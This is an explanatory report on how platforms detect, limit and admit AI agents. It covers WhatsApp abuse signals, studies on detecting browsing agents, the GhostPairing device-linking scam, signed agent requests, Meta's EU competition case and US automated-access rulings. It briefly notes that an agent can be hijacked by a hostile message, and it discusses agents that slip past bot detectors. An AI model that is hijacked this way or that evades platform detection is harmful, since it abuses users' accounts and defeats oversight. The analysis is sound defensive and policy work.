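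WhatsApp's main fix was to limit how many different accounts one account can look up over its lifetime. A strict cap on total queries would have disrupted normal use, because an ordinary phone repeatedly looks up the same contacts. Someone with 300 contacts might generate 10,000 lookups in a year, but for only 300 different accounts. To protect privacy, WhatsApp estimates the number of different accounts statistically. It also uses these estimates to train models that recognise likely scrapers early, and it has restricted how many public profile pictures and "about" texts a user can retrieve.

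The study shows that WhatsApp's server allowed far more lookups than its app did. The app has no screen for checking 50,000 strangers at once, which limited people who used it but not a program that connected directly to the server, as an agent on a linked device also does. The researchers used an ordinary program they had written, not an AI agent, to work through a list. They only looked up accounts, so the results don't show that anyone could have sent messages at the same speed.

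The new cap should work fairly well even if many accounts act together. WhatsApp hasn't disclosed the cap, but if it were 10,000 lookups per account, checking 63 billion numbers would take 6.3 million accounts instead of five. The 500 agent users from the earlier example could check only 5 million numbers between them. A lifetime cap works for lookups because most people need to look up only a limited number of others. A lifetime cap on messages is harder to set, since a talkative person may legitimately send hundreds of thousands over the years.

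### Signals that separate people from bots

Most abuse isn't fast enough to hit a rate limit, so platforms also look for suspicious patterns. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company did this without being able to read messages. Its systems looked at several things:

- **Registration.** A new account was more suspicious if someone had recently abused a similar phone number or the same computer network.
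- **Speed.** WhatsApp gives the example of an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering.
- **Typing.** If an account kept sending messages without ever triggering the "typing" indicator, a program might be writing them.
- **Complaints.** WhatsApp reviewed accounts that other people reported or blocked, and gave more weight to a report about a first message from an unknown number.

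At the time, WhatsApp was banning more than two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, over 75% of them without a recent user report. It has probably changed its systems a good deal since then, but it still has to rely largely on how accounts behave.

WhatsApp designed these signals to catch spammers, who have to obtain many phone numbers and use them quickly before losing them. A user's agent, by contrast, works from a number the user may have had for years and mostly writes to people who already know that number. In 2019, WhatsApp suggested that spammers might lack the technical skill to fake the "typing" indicator, but OpenClaw now has this feature built in, so the indicator is much weaker evidence that a person is typing.

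Failing to detect such an agent does little harm if it only answers the user's friends. But if it starts to misbehave, for example because someone has hijacked it with a hostile message, the account's age, number and contacts still look normal. WhatsApp might recognise the text of a known scam if it could read the messages, but it sees them only when a recipient reports them. Letting WhatsApp scan every chat would help it find misbehaving agents, but would take away the privacy that encryption gives everyone else.

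Websites have more information to use, because code on a page can record how a visitor moves the mouse, scrolls and types. Many detectors use this information to classify visitors as people or bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors classify an agent. They trained four types of detector on simulated bots and on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. They then tried the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. Claude's ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

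| Type of detector | Agent sessions it classified as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer, a more complex neural network | 34.5% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, another method based on decision trees | 0% |

XGBoost caught every session, but the researchers think it did so by coincidence. It relied on missing mouse and scroll data, which they expect to be a brittle way to detect agents. When they trained the detectors on examples of agent sessions as a third category, three types of detector found every agent session, and still did after the researchers made the agent's mouse movements imitate a person's. These detectors picked up on how Playwright passes clicks to the browser, so they had learned to recognise the tool rather than the model's reasoning.

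These perfect scores come from one model and one automation tool. The people in the study solved CAPTCHAs, whereas the agent did other tasks, so the detectors may partly have learned to distinguish the tasks. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) made a fairer comparison, in which people and seven browsing agents did the same three things on a test website: book a flight, shop and take part in a forum. Bot detection from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caught only one of the seven agents. A detector based on typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour caught all seven and could also tell them apart.

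Websites may be able to recover much of their lost ability to detect abuse by training their detectors on agents. Even then, a thief with a stolen login cookie could use the same agent as the customer, and the website would see the same mouse movements.

### A thief's device and a user's agent

On WhatsApp, the resemblance between thieves and agents is closer, because the linking fraud mentioned earlier works through the same feature as an agent. The security company Gen discovered one such campaign in Czechia and named it GhostPairing. Researchers documented it in December 2025, as Mascellino notes in *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (2026). Gen's *GhostPairing Attacks* describes what usually happened:

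1. The victim received a short message from a friend's account, such as "Hey, I just found your photo!", with a link to a page that imitated Facebook.
2. The page asked for the victim's phone number, supposedly as a security check, and passed it to WhatsApp's real service for linking a device.
3. WhatsApp produced a pairing code. The page displayed it and told the victim to enter it in WhatsApp to see the photo.
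4. The victim entered the code, and WhatsApp linked the attacker's browser to the account.

The attackers then used the account to send the same message to the victim's contacts. They seldom used QR codes, because most victims read the message on the phone they would have needed to scan the code. Gen also found the same page design at many web addresses and concluded that someone was probably selling it as a kit.

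Variations spread during 2026. In February, the Singapore Police Force warned of messages asking people to vote for a friend's child in a dance competition (*Police Advisory Involving The Compromise Of Whatsapp Accounts*, 2026). In May, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre received a growing number of reports of a similar trick (*Week 21*, 2026). By August, the contests included ballet performances and dog competitions (Malwarebytes, *WhatsApp account takeover scam asks you to “vote for my friend”*, 2026).

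Some of the Swiss victims instead gave away the code for registering WhatsApp on a new phone. WhatsApp then logs the victim out, which is hard to miss. Linking a device is much harder to notice because the victim's phone keeps working. Malwarebytes points out that there are also no password-reset emails or failed-login alerts, because there has been no ordinary login. The Singapore police said victims found out only when their contacts mentioned the strange requests.

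The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA say Russian intelligence also used this method in a worldwide campaign, getting into thousands of messaging accounts by linking devices or taking the accounts over completely. The known targets included officials, military personnel and journalists, and most used Signal, another encrypted messaging app (FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026)). The campaign was still going in June, according to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026).

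The table compares what WhatsApp can observe about a thief's linked device and a user's agent. The entries on activity and complaints are inferences from how agents and scammers behave.

| What WhatsApp can observe | A user's agent | A thief's device |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The owner approved the device | The owner approved the device, without understanding what it was |
| The owner's phone | Keeps working | Keeps working |
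| Location of the new device | The user's home, or a data centre that may be abroad | Often far from the owner |
| Messages sent | Replies in existing chats, at any hour | A burst of messages to many contacts, or none if the thief only reads |
| Complaints from contacts | Few, unless the agent makes mistakes | Likely once the scam spreads |

A linked device isn't suspicious in itself. Gegenhuber and colleagues found at least one on 8.8% of WhatsApp accounts, or about 300 million. The clearest difference in the table is the burst of messages, but by the time WhatsApp sees it, the scam has already reached the victim's friends. A spy may read messages for months without sending any, much like an agent whose user has asked it only for a daily summary.

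The user may not notice the thief either. If a friend asks about an odd message, the user may assume the agent made a mistake and never check the list of linked devices.

### Warnings at the moment of linking

The best time to intervene is before the device joins the account, because the two are so hard to distinguish afterward. Meta (2026) announced in March that WhatsApp would warn people when "behavioral signals" made a request to link a device look suspicious, and would show them where the request came from. WhatsApp also tells them that the device could read recent chats and send messages as the user, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp protects users from a common device-linking scam*. The user can then cancel or continue.

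WhatsApp hasn't said what triggers its warning about linking a device. WABetaInfo thinks one likely signal is a device in a different place from the phone, and notes that people may see the warning when they link a device of their own. Someone who rents a server abroad for their agent could easily see it. They would be right to continue, but if they link agents often, they may get used to dismissing the warning, even when a scammer sends the request.

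Gen also suggested limiting attempts to link many phone numbers from the same infrastructure. This would hinder anyone running a GhostPairing kit, but it could also block an honest company that hosts agents, which links its customers' accounts from its own servers.

WhatsApp might instead check what software the new device runs. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a safety warning for unofficial Web clients* (2026) reported in September that WhatsApp was already detecting unofficial web clients in the background but was still developing the warning for users. Some of these clients are easy to recognise because they contain mistakes. In the Vienna data, one encryption key that should have been unique appeared more than 83,000 times, only on linked devices and mostly in Nigeria. Gegenhuber and colleagues suspect that a faulty unofficial client was the cause.

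Detecting unofficial software would help WhatsApp find agents and malicious libraries such as lotusbail, but it may do little against GhostPairing. Gen's account suggests that the attackers connected an ordinary browser to WhatsApp Web, the official client. If so, the check would miss them while still flagging an honest user's agent.

### How agents add to the false alarms

Suppose WhatsApp has a detector for hijacked accounts that can't distinguish a thief's device from an agent. Of 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 have been hijacked and another 10,000 run agents. The detector flags 95% of both groups and 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

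| Accounts | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Running an agent | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| All others | 989,000 | 1% | 9,890 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 20,340 |

Only 950 of the 20,340 flags, or 4.7%, are hijackings. If the 10,000 account holders who use agents stopped using them, the detector would flag 1% of the 999,000 accounts that are not hijacked, or 9,990. Hijackings would then make up 8.7% of the 10,940 total flags.

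Most flags are therefore false even without agents, because hijackings are rare and 1% of a very large group is still a lot of people. Agents nearly double the number of flags, though the same hijackings are still flagged. The extra flags matter if people have to review them. A team that could review at most 10,940 flags would find all 950 flagged hijackings without agents, but only about 511 with them if it couldn't tell which flags to review first.

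WhatsApp could skip the review and log out every flagged device automatically. That would remove the 950 thieves, but also disconnect 9,500 agents whose users wanted them and interrupt 9,890 other people. It could also make the detector flag fewer devices, but it would then miss more hijackings.

The result depends heavily on how many people use agents and how closely the agents' behavior resembles that of thieves. If 100,000 of the million accounts ran agents, fewer than 1% of the flags would be hijackings. If a better detector flagged only 20% of the original 10,000 agents, that share would recover to 7.4%. A sudden burst of messages to dozens of contacts is one signal that might distinguish thieves from agents, but it wouldn't help detect thieves who only read.

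If users could register their agents, WhatsApp could exclude registered agents from the count, and the share would return to about 8.8%. But a thief would also want to register a device as an agent. WhatsApp would have to ask the phone's owner to confirm the registration, and the victims of GhostPairing had already confirmed a request they didn't understand.

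## How platforms detect, block and admit agents

Few agents register with the platforms they use, so a platform has to recognise agents before it can limit them or choose which to accept.

### Telling one agent from another

Wang's detector could already tell seven browsing agents apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also examined the connection between the agent and the website. They built a site of seven short pages with small tasks, such as submitting an email address or finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel.

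Six agents visited the site 30 times each. Three were the computer-use agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the others were the open-source agents AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 30 people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers, which follow links and copy pages, made 30 visits each.

The researchers trained a classifier on 29 of the 30 visits from each group and used it to classify the one left out. They repeated this until they had classified every visit.

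| Signal | What the website examines | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | How quickly and regularly requests arrive | 85.7% |
| Connection | The options a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Headers | The lines in which a program describes itself and its request | 82.0% |
| Behaviour (people and agents only) | Clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movement | 100% |
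| All four (people and agents only) | | 100% |

Behaviour was the most useful signal because the agents operate pages differently. Some typed one character at a time, for example, while Skyvern filled in a form without pressing any keys. The connection and headers were much less useful for identifying the three large companies' agents, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which looked almost identical in both. The classifier never correctly recognised Gemini from either signal alone.

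A website can't observe much behaviour at the start of a visit. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score was a little over 60%. This score falls when the classifier misses an agent's visits or attributes someone else's visits to that agent. A shop that wants to stop an agent before it opens a customer's order history would have to act on this weaker evidence or, as Kang and colleagues suggest, make every visitor pass through a harmless page first.

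The test site probably contributed to the perfect score. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the last page on every visit, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The classifier could use such differences, but an ordinary shop has no page designed to produce them. All the human visitors used the researchers' laptop, so the connection signals may partly have identified that laptop. When the researchers removed signals that could reveal the visitor's computer or network, the connection and headers became somewhat less informative, but behaviour still identified every visitor.

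Even on the same site, classifying one agent correctly 30 times out of 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The researchers did not test the classifier on new versions of agents or on agents it had never seen. They expect its accuracy to decline as agents change, so a website would have to keep collecting examples. They also left disguised agents for future work, although they argue that imitating a person convincingly at every level would take considerable resources.

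The study also does not show how well a website would recognise Comet. Most of the tested agents ran a "headless" browser, which has no visible window, and their requests often revealed this. Comet's assistant works in the customer's own visible browser, which probably gives websites fewer clues.

A classifier that recognised Comet could still help settle a dispute over an order for the wrong printer ink, because the shop could record that an agent had probably placed the order.

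### Terms, warnings and bans

Most platforms already have rules they can apply to an agent once they recognise it. They put these rules in the terms a user accepts when opening an account, as Anthropic and Google did for their subscriptions. These terms give the platform grounds to act against the user's account, but the agent's maker may not have an account to close.

Websites also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and Kang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI crawlers ignored the file. They also cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block AI crawlers.

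WhatsApp's main penalty is an account ban, but the company is also developing a milder response for people who connect unofficial software. WABetaInfo, which examines test versions of WhatsApp, found a warning about unofficial web clients in an Android version at the end of August 2026. It appears on the screen that lists linked devices and tells the user to switch to the official WhatsApp Web. The user can dismiss the warning, but it keeps returning until they switch. WhatsApp had not turned it on even for its testers and had given no release date.

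The warning can appear for a browser extension that displays WhatsApp Web in a different layout or for a program that replaces the web client completely. WhatsApp can't see what either does with the messages, so it treats a harmless extension and a tampered library as the same kind of risk.

In April, WhatsApp alerted about 200 people in Italy after someone used a fake version of the app to install government-grade spyware on their iPhones. A warning would help people deceived in this way, because they believe they are using the real WhatsApp.

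A user who has deliberately linked OpenClaw would learn nothing from WhatsApp's warning, and would presumably see it for as long as the agent stayed connected. If a thief then linked a second unofficial client, the user might overlook the same warning. WhatsApp could reduce this problem by naming the device that caused the warning and alerting the user again when another unofficial client is linked.

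A ban can be wrong in two ways. WhatsApp might mistake an official client for an unofficial one, or it might correctly detect an agent that has done no harm. A banned user can request a review in the app, which could correct the first kind of mistake. A review is less likely to help the agent's user, because WhatsApp can reply that its terms forbid the software regardless of how the agent behaved.

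A user's chances of a successful appeal can depend heavily on the company, as the disputes over model subscriptions showed. Businesses that use WhatsApp's official interface have a clearer appeals procedure.

For a first offence, WhatsApp could log out the linked device and explain why, so the user would keep their private conversations. It could reserve bans for spam and repeated violations.

### WhatsApp's separate chats for agents

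WhatsApp is also testing an official way to connect an agent. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* described the Android test in September 2026, and a test on iPhones followed later that month.

The user opens WhatsApp's settings, gives the agent a name and a photo, and receives an API key. They paste the key into the service that hosts the agent, and the agent can then answer in its own chat. An account can have up to five agents, which may be simple bots that don't use AI.

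On WhatsApp, the agent sees only what the user sends it in their chat. It can't read the user's other conversations, contacts or media, and the user can't add it to a group. Messages pass through a Meta service that works on behalf of the agent's developer, so WhatsApp doesn't consider the chat end-to-end encrypted. iGeeksBlog's *WhatsApp may let users connect up to five third-party AI agents* reports that WhatsApp's Help Center gives the same explanation.

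In late September, very few people in selected countries had the feature, and WABetaInfo expected a wide release to take some months. WhatsApp does not appear to have released it widely since.

The table compares the agent chat with the two existing ways to run an agent on WhatsApp. Because Meta runs the service in between, we infer that it can cut off a single agent in the new chats.

| | Linked device | Agent chat, in testing | Business interface |
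|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | All the user's chats | What the user sends it | What people send to the business |
| Whom it can write to | Anyone the user can | Only the user | Customers, with limits after 24 hours |
| End-to-end encryption | Yes, as far as the agent's device | No | No, when Meta processes the messages |
| Who can stop only the agent | The user or WhatsApp, by logging out the device | The user, by removing the agent, and probably Meta | The business or Meta |

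The agent chat makes it much clearer who wrote a message. The agent writes under its own name, in a chat that WhatsApp knows belongs to an agent, and it can't message anyone else as the user. WhatsApp would also know which account created the agent. But it wouldn't necessarily know which company's software or model is answering, because users choose the agent's name and photo, and a key alone doesn't prove it.

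The user's instructions also pass through Meta's service. If Meta kept them, it could have evidence of what the user asked for. WhatsApp lacks that evidence when someone uses a linked device. How long Meta keeps messages from agent chats is unclear. For the Cloud API, Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* gives a maximum of 30 days and says Meta manages the encryption keys for the business.

Such a record would cover only the chat. If the user asked the agent to buy something, Meta might have the request but not the agent's clicks in the shop.

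The user gives up some privacy in return for this oversight. The agent's developer can read the messages, and the chat doesn't support disappearing messages. Removing an agent disconnects it but leaves the old conversation on the user's screen. Anyone who holds the API key has full control of the agent, so a thief who copied it might be able to answer in the agent's place. The user can stop this by generating a new key.

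The user's contacts gain privacy because the user again chooses which of the contacts' messages to pass on. But if the user pastes in a friend's message, it leaves the encrypted conversation and goes through Meta's service, and the friend may never know.

The new chat is also less useful for people who want help with a full inbox, though it suits those who want to talk to an agent on WhatsApp. An agent there could not have asked the supplier to deliver on Tuesday. The user could paste in the supplier's message, ask for a reply and copy it back. This removes most of the doubt about who sent the reply, but the user still does much of the work they wanted to delegate.

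### How an agent can sign its web requests

Websites have no settings page where every visitor's agent could collect a key. They need a way to recognise an agent they have never dealt with before, and a user-agent string isn't enough because any program can copy it. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let agents prove their identity with a digital signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

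1. The agent maker creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. Before the agent sends a request, it uses the private key to sign certain details. These include the name of the website it is visiting, the address where the public key is published, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
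3. The agent sends the request with the signature and the address of the public key.
4. The website fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website can apply its own rules to the agent. It might allow the request, set a rate limit for everything signed under that address, or refuse it.

The web address acts as the agent's identity. An agent maker can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because websites still recognise the address. Another program can claim the same address, but it fails the check unless it has the private key.

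Rate limits could benefit most, because if the 500 copies of an agent in the earlier example all signed under one address, the platform could count their requests together. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent maker publish a description of its agent, including its purpose and expected request rate. The platform could then detect when the agent exceeded its declared rate, but the maker writes the description and could understate what the agent does.

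### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a certain address signed the details it covers. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The proposal doesn't identify human users or give them a way to record that they delegated a task.

If a customer's agent orders the wrong ink, a signature on the request could show the shop that it came from, for example, Perplexity's software. But Perplexity's millions of requests could all carry signatures linked to the same address, so the signature would not show which customer sent the agent or what they typed.

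The signature may not cover even the order itself. The basic version covers the website's name but not the particular page, and the signature covers the contents of a submitted form only if the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint computed from those contents. A shop could therefore receive an order with a valid signature that doesn't commit the agent to a particular cartridge or quantity. The proposal leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing it would slow down large uploads.

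Someone who obtained a request with a basic signature could also attach that signature to a different request to the same website until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let agents sign more details of the request, which limits how a copied signature can be used. Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about one minute for its own service, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

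Cloudflare engineer Christopher Patton wrote to a standards mailing list that he and his colleague Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the signature method might not be secure enough for this purpose. They proposed linking each signature to the encrypted connection that carried it, so that a signature copied from one connection would fail on another.

Signed requests are also harder to rely on when an agent runs on a user's own computer. If the agent maker put the same private key in every copy, a user could extract it and sign requests from any program, much as other programs can present Gemini CLI's published details to Google. The maker could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, or give every copy a separate key. Users of OpenClaw could each publish their own key, but a website would have no information about a key from an address it had never encountered.

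An investigator trying to trace an unknown agent could still use a signature to learn which company to ask for records, as long as that company keeps its key safe. This works only for web requests, so it would not identify a linked device that sends messages through WhatsApp.

The proposal also works only for agents that choose to sign, so a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is a person. It is aimed at honest software that wants websites to recognise it, and it doesn't stop an agent maker from abandoning an address with a bad reputation for a new one.

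Adoption is still early. Cloudflare's firewall and bot-management products check the signatures, according to *web-bot-auth*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, Major works at Google, and an Amazon employee helped write the companion proposal, but this doesn't mean that their companies' agents sign requests. Kang and colleagues found no non-standard headers in requests from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which suggests that those agents were not signing requests during the test.

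The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a working group on the proposal. The group aimed to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the version that Meunier and Major published on 1 September was still a working draft.

Agent makers also need a reason to sign, since websites could use signatures to block agents, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet. A website that wants signatures could offer something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher rate limit.

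### Meta's rule and the European competition case

A platform can refuse an agent maker for commercial reasons even if the maker identifies itself fully, as happened on WhatsApp's business interface. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's head of competition policy, said that until January 2026 people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

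Meta's new WhatsApp terms then excluded companies whose main service was AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. An airline could presumably still use a chatbot to answer questions about its flights, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. Meta's own assistant stayed on WhatsApp.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, which led it to order Meta in June 2026 to restore free access. This was only the second time the Commission had imposed interim measures under the current competition regulation, which the EU adopted in 2002.

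To use that power, the European Commission has to show that a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that waiting for a final decision risks serious and irreparable harm. On the first point, the Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently held a dominant position among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta had built the business interface for other companies and let AI assistants use it, then closed it to its competitors. On the second, the Commission argued that the market for AI assistants was developing so fast that rivals might lose their chance to compete before the investigation ended.

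Meta announced an appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach". It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On price, Ribera replied that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but she gave no figures.

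Meta's complaint is partly fair, since running the interface costs money and OpenAI can afford to contribute. But without the figures, outsiders can't judge whether Meta's fee only covered its costs or was high enough to make a rival's service unprofitable.

The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The technical argument resembles the ones Anthropic and Google made about the load from outside agents. A platform with a real capacity problem can usually address it by rate-limiting rivals to its own assistant without shutting them out.

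The order can last until June 2029 if the investigation hasn't finished by then. If Meta disobeys it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The order is temporary, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

### Whether closed routes lead people to unofficial ones

Critics of restrictions like Meta's can argue that such rules make agents harder to supervise, because people whose preferred assistant loses its official interface may connect an assistant through an unofficial one. Meta would then have no registered company to contact or suspend, and the agent could read messages from the user's friends.

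Companies that sell unofficial connections advertise them as a way to avoid the burdens of the official route. *Give Your AI Agent WhatsApp* (Roth, 2026), an article for the automation company Blueticks, promises customers an agent on their own number with no business verification, message templates or per-message fees. As marketing, the article shows what the company thinks will attract customers, but not how many people switched from the official route or why.

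Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants probably explains only a small part of the demand for unofficial interfaces. A person who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp to ask questions could open ChatGPT's own app, which is easier than linking an agent to a personal account. OpenClaw's developers gave other reasons for dropping the official interface. A company as prominent as OpenAI would also take considerable legal and commercial risk by connecting millions of customers through a reverse-engineered client.

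The argument is stronger for tasks that no official interface supports. Roth's example is a person with 43 unread conversations who wants an agent to find the four that matter and draft replies. WhatsApp's official interfaces would not allow this even if they were free and open to every company. A warning or a ban might deter some of these users, but it would not give them an approved way to do the task.

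Telegram lets the owner of a business account connect a registered bot that answers within limits the owner sets. WhatsApp could offer something similar for selected chats, with a label on the agent's replies and a switch that disconnects only the agent. It would have to decide whether the other person in each chat must agree first. Requiring agreement would protect those people best, but an agent that needed permission from all 43 contacts would be of little use to Roth's customer. That customer could still link an agent today without asking any of them.

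## United States court rulings on automated access before AI agents

A platform that can't block unapproved software can sue the people who make or use it. Long before AI agents existed, American companies sued over programs that bought tickets, copied profiles or posted messages for users. Most of the important rulings come from federal courts in California. Appeals from those courts go to the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in nine western states but not elsewhere.

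### What a platform has to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It is primarily a criminal statute, but victims can also sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing over unwanted access has to prove that the defendant:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- had no authorization, or went beyond it
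- obtained information by doing so
- took it from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

The U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030* defines loss to include the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the system, and revenue lost because the service was interrupted. A shop that earned less because agents skipped its advertisements would probably struggle to count that as loss, since its service kept running. A few other harms, such as physical injury, can take the place of the $5,000 loss requirement.

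The same words also define a crime, for which a first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage. Courts therefore resolve doubts about the wording in the defendant's favour, even when a company is only suing for money.

Platforms usually add claims under state law, such as breach of contract or trespass to chattels. Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which courts have extended to computer servers.

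| Claim | What the platform has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Access without permission, information obtained, and $5,000 of loss | Courts read the law narrowly |
| Breach of contract | The defendant agreed to the terms and broke them | It doesn't reach people who never agreed, and the harm may be hard to price |
| Trespass to chattels | The defendant interfered with the platform's computers without consent | In California, the platform needs actual or threatened harm to its property |

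Courts have applied trespass inconsistently to automated visits. In 2000, a federal court in California found that eBay would probably win a trespass claim against a site that copied its auction listings, even without physical damage to its servers. In 2003, another federal judge in California held that copying information from Ticketmaster's public website was not enough by itself to be trespass. California's Supreme Court set the harm requirement for trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

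### Software for ticket brokers

Ticketmaster had more success in 2007 against RMG Technologies, which sold ticket brokers software that moved through Ticketmaster's site automatically and got past its CAPTCHAs. Brokers could then request tickets much faster than ordinary fans. A federal district court in California granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial and depends partly on who seems likely to win.

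The hacking claim failed at this stage because Ticketmaster hadn't shown that RMG in particular had caused $5,000 of loss. But the judge thought Ticketmaster would probably win on contract and copyright. RMG had itself visited the site while bound by terms that prohibited automated use.

In the copyright ruling, the judge applied a federal law against circumvention. It forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools designed mainly for that purpose. The judge treated the CAPTCHA as such a measure, so RMG could be liable for supplying the software even though it was the brokers who used it to buy tickets.

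### Facebook's users agreed, but Facebook didn't

Of these cases, the dispute between Facebook and Power Ventures most resembles one over an AI agent. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008, it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. If a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on that user's Facebook profile, and in many cases this sent messages to the user's friends.

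Facebook found out about the campaign on 1 December and sent Power a letter the same day telling it to stop. Facebook also tried to get Power to register for its official interface, Facebook Connect, but Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's internet address, and Power switched to others. By the time the campaign ended in January, Facebook's system had sent more than 60,000 emails promoting Power.

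In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it continued its campaign after receiving Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough, much as if they had let a friend use their computer.

The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank then bans him, he can't return just because his friend still lets him use the box. Power likewise needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which owned the servers.

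In Facebook v. Power Ventures, Facebook's cease-and-desist letter mattered more than its technical block. Getting around an IP address block is not enough by itself for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a blocked user may not know the reason for the block, or may blame a roommate who shares the connection. Breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself either. But Power had received a direct warning, and its executives discussed in emails how to evade the blocks.

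Facebook met the $5,000 threshold with the hours its staff spent investigating and responding. The court also held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because he had directed the campaign.

Facebook lost its claim under a law against misleading commercial email. The judges found that messages sent within Facebook were not misleading in naming users as the senders, because the users had authorised them and the text named Power. By contrast, a message sent by an agent linked to a WhatsApp account usually names only the user.

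Facebook never suspended a user's account or revoked anyone's credentials in the dispute, according to a brief (2016) on the website of Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime. This matters because Facebook was objecting to the software while still allowing access to the people who had chosen to use it.

### The Supreme Court's gates

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate in an official database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose, so prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorized access.

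The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the phrase covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Otherwise, the justices warned, anyone who broke a rule about using an office computer could be a criminal. They described a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular part of it.

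ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the court did not decide whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or whether a written rule is enough. Kerr had urged the justices to require a technical barrier.

### LinkedIn's public profiles

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles in bulk and sold employers analyses of their staff. LinkedIn told it to stop, as Facebook had told Power. hiQ sued and obtained a preliminary injunction in 2017 that prevented LinkedIn from blocking it. The case went to the Supreme Court, which sent it back to be reconsidered in light of *Van Buren*.

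In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit again upheld the injunction. The court distinguished computer systems that are open to everyone from those that require permission, which a visitor may have or lack, making three kinds in all. Anyone with a browser could read the profiles hiQ copied, so LinkedIn had no permission to withdraw. Power had collected data behind Facebook's login, which is why Facebook's letter made Power's further access unauthorized, while LinkedIn's letter probably didn't have that effect on hiQ.

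The hiQ ruling reached only a probable conclusion about whether the CFAA applied. hiQ had only to raise serious questions on that point, because the balance of hardship strongly favoured hiQ.

LinkedIn still won eventually. Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022) reports that hiQ hired temporary workers to check identities while logged in to LinkedIn, and that the workers created fake accounts after LinkedIn noticed them. In November 2022, the district court found that both the fake accounts and hiQ's automated copying had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. It left some of hiQ's defences for trial, including the argument that LinkedIn had tolerated the copying for years.

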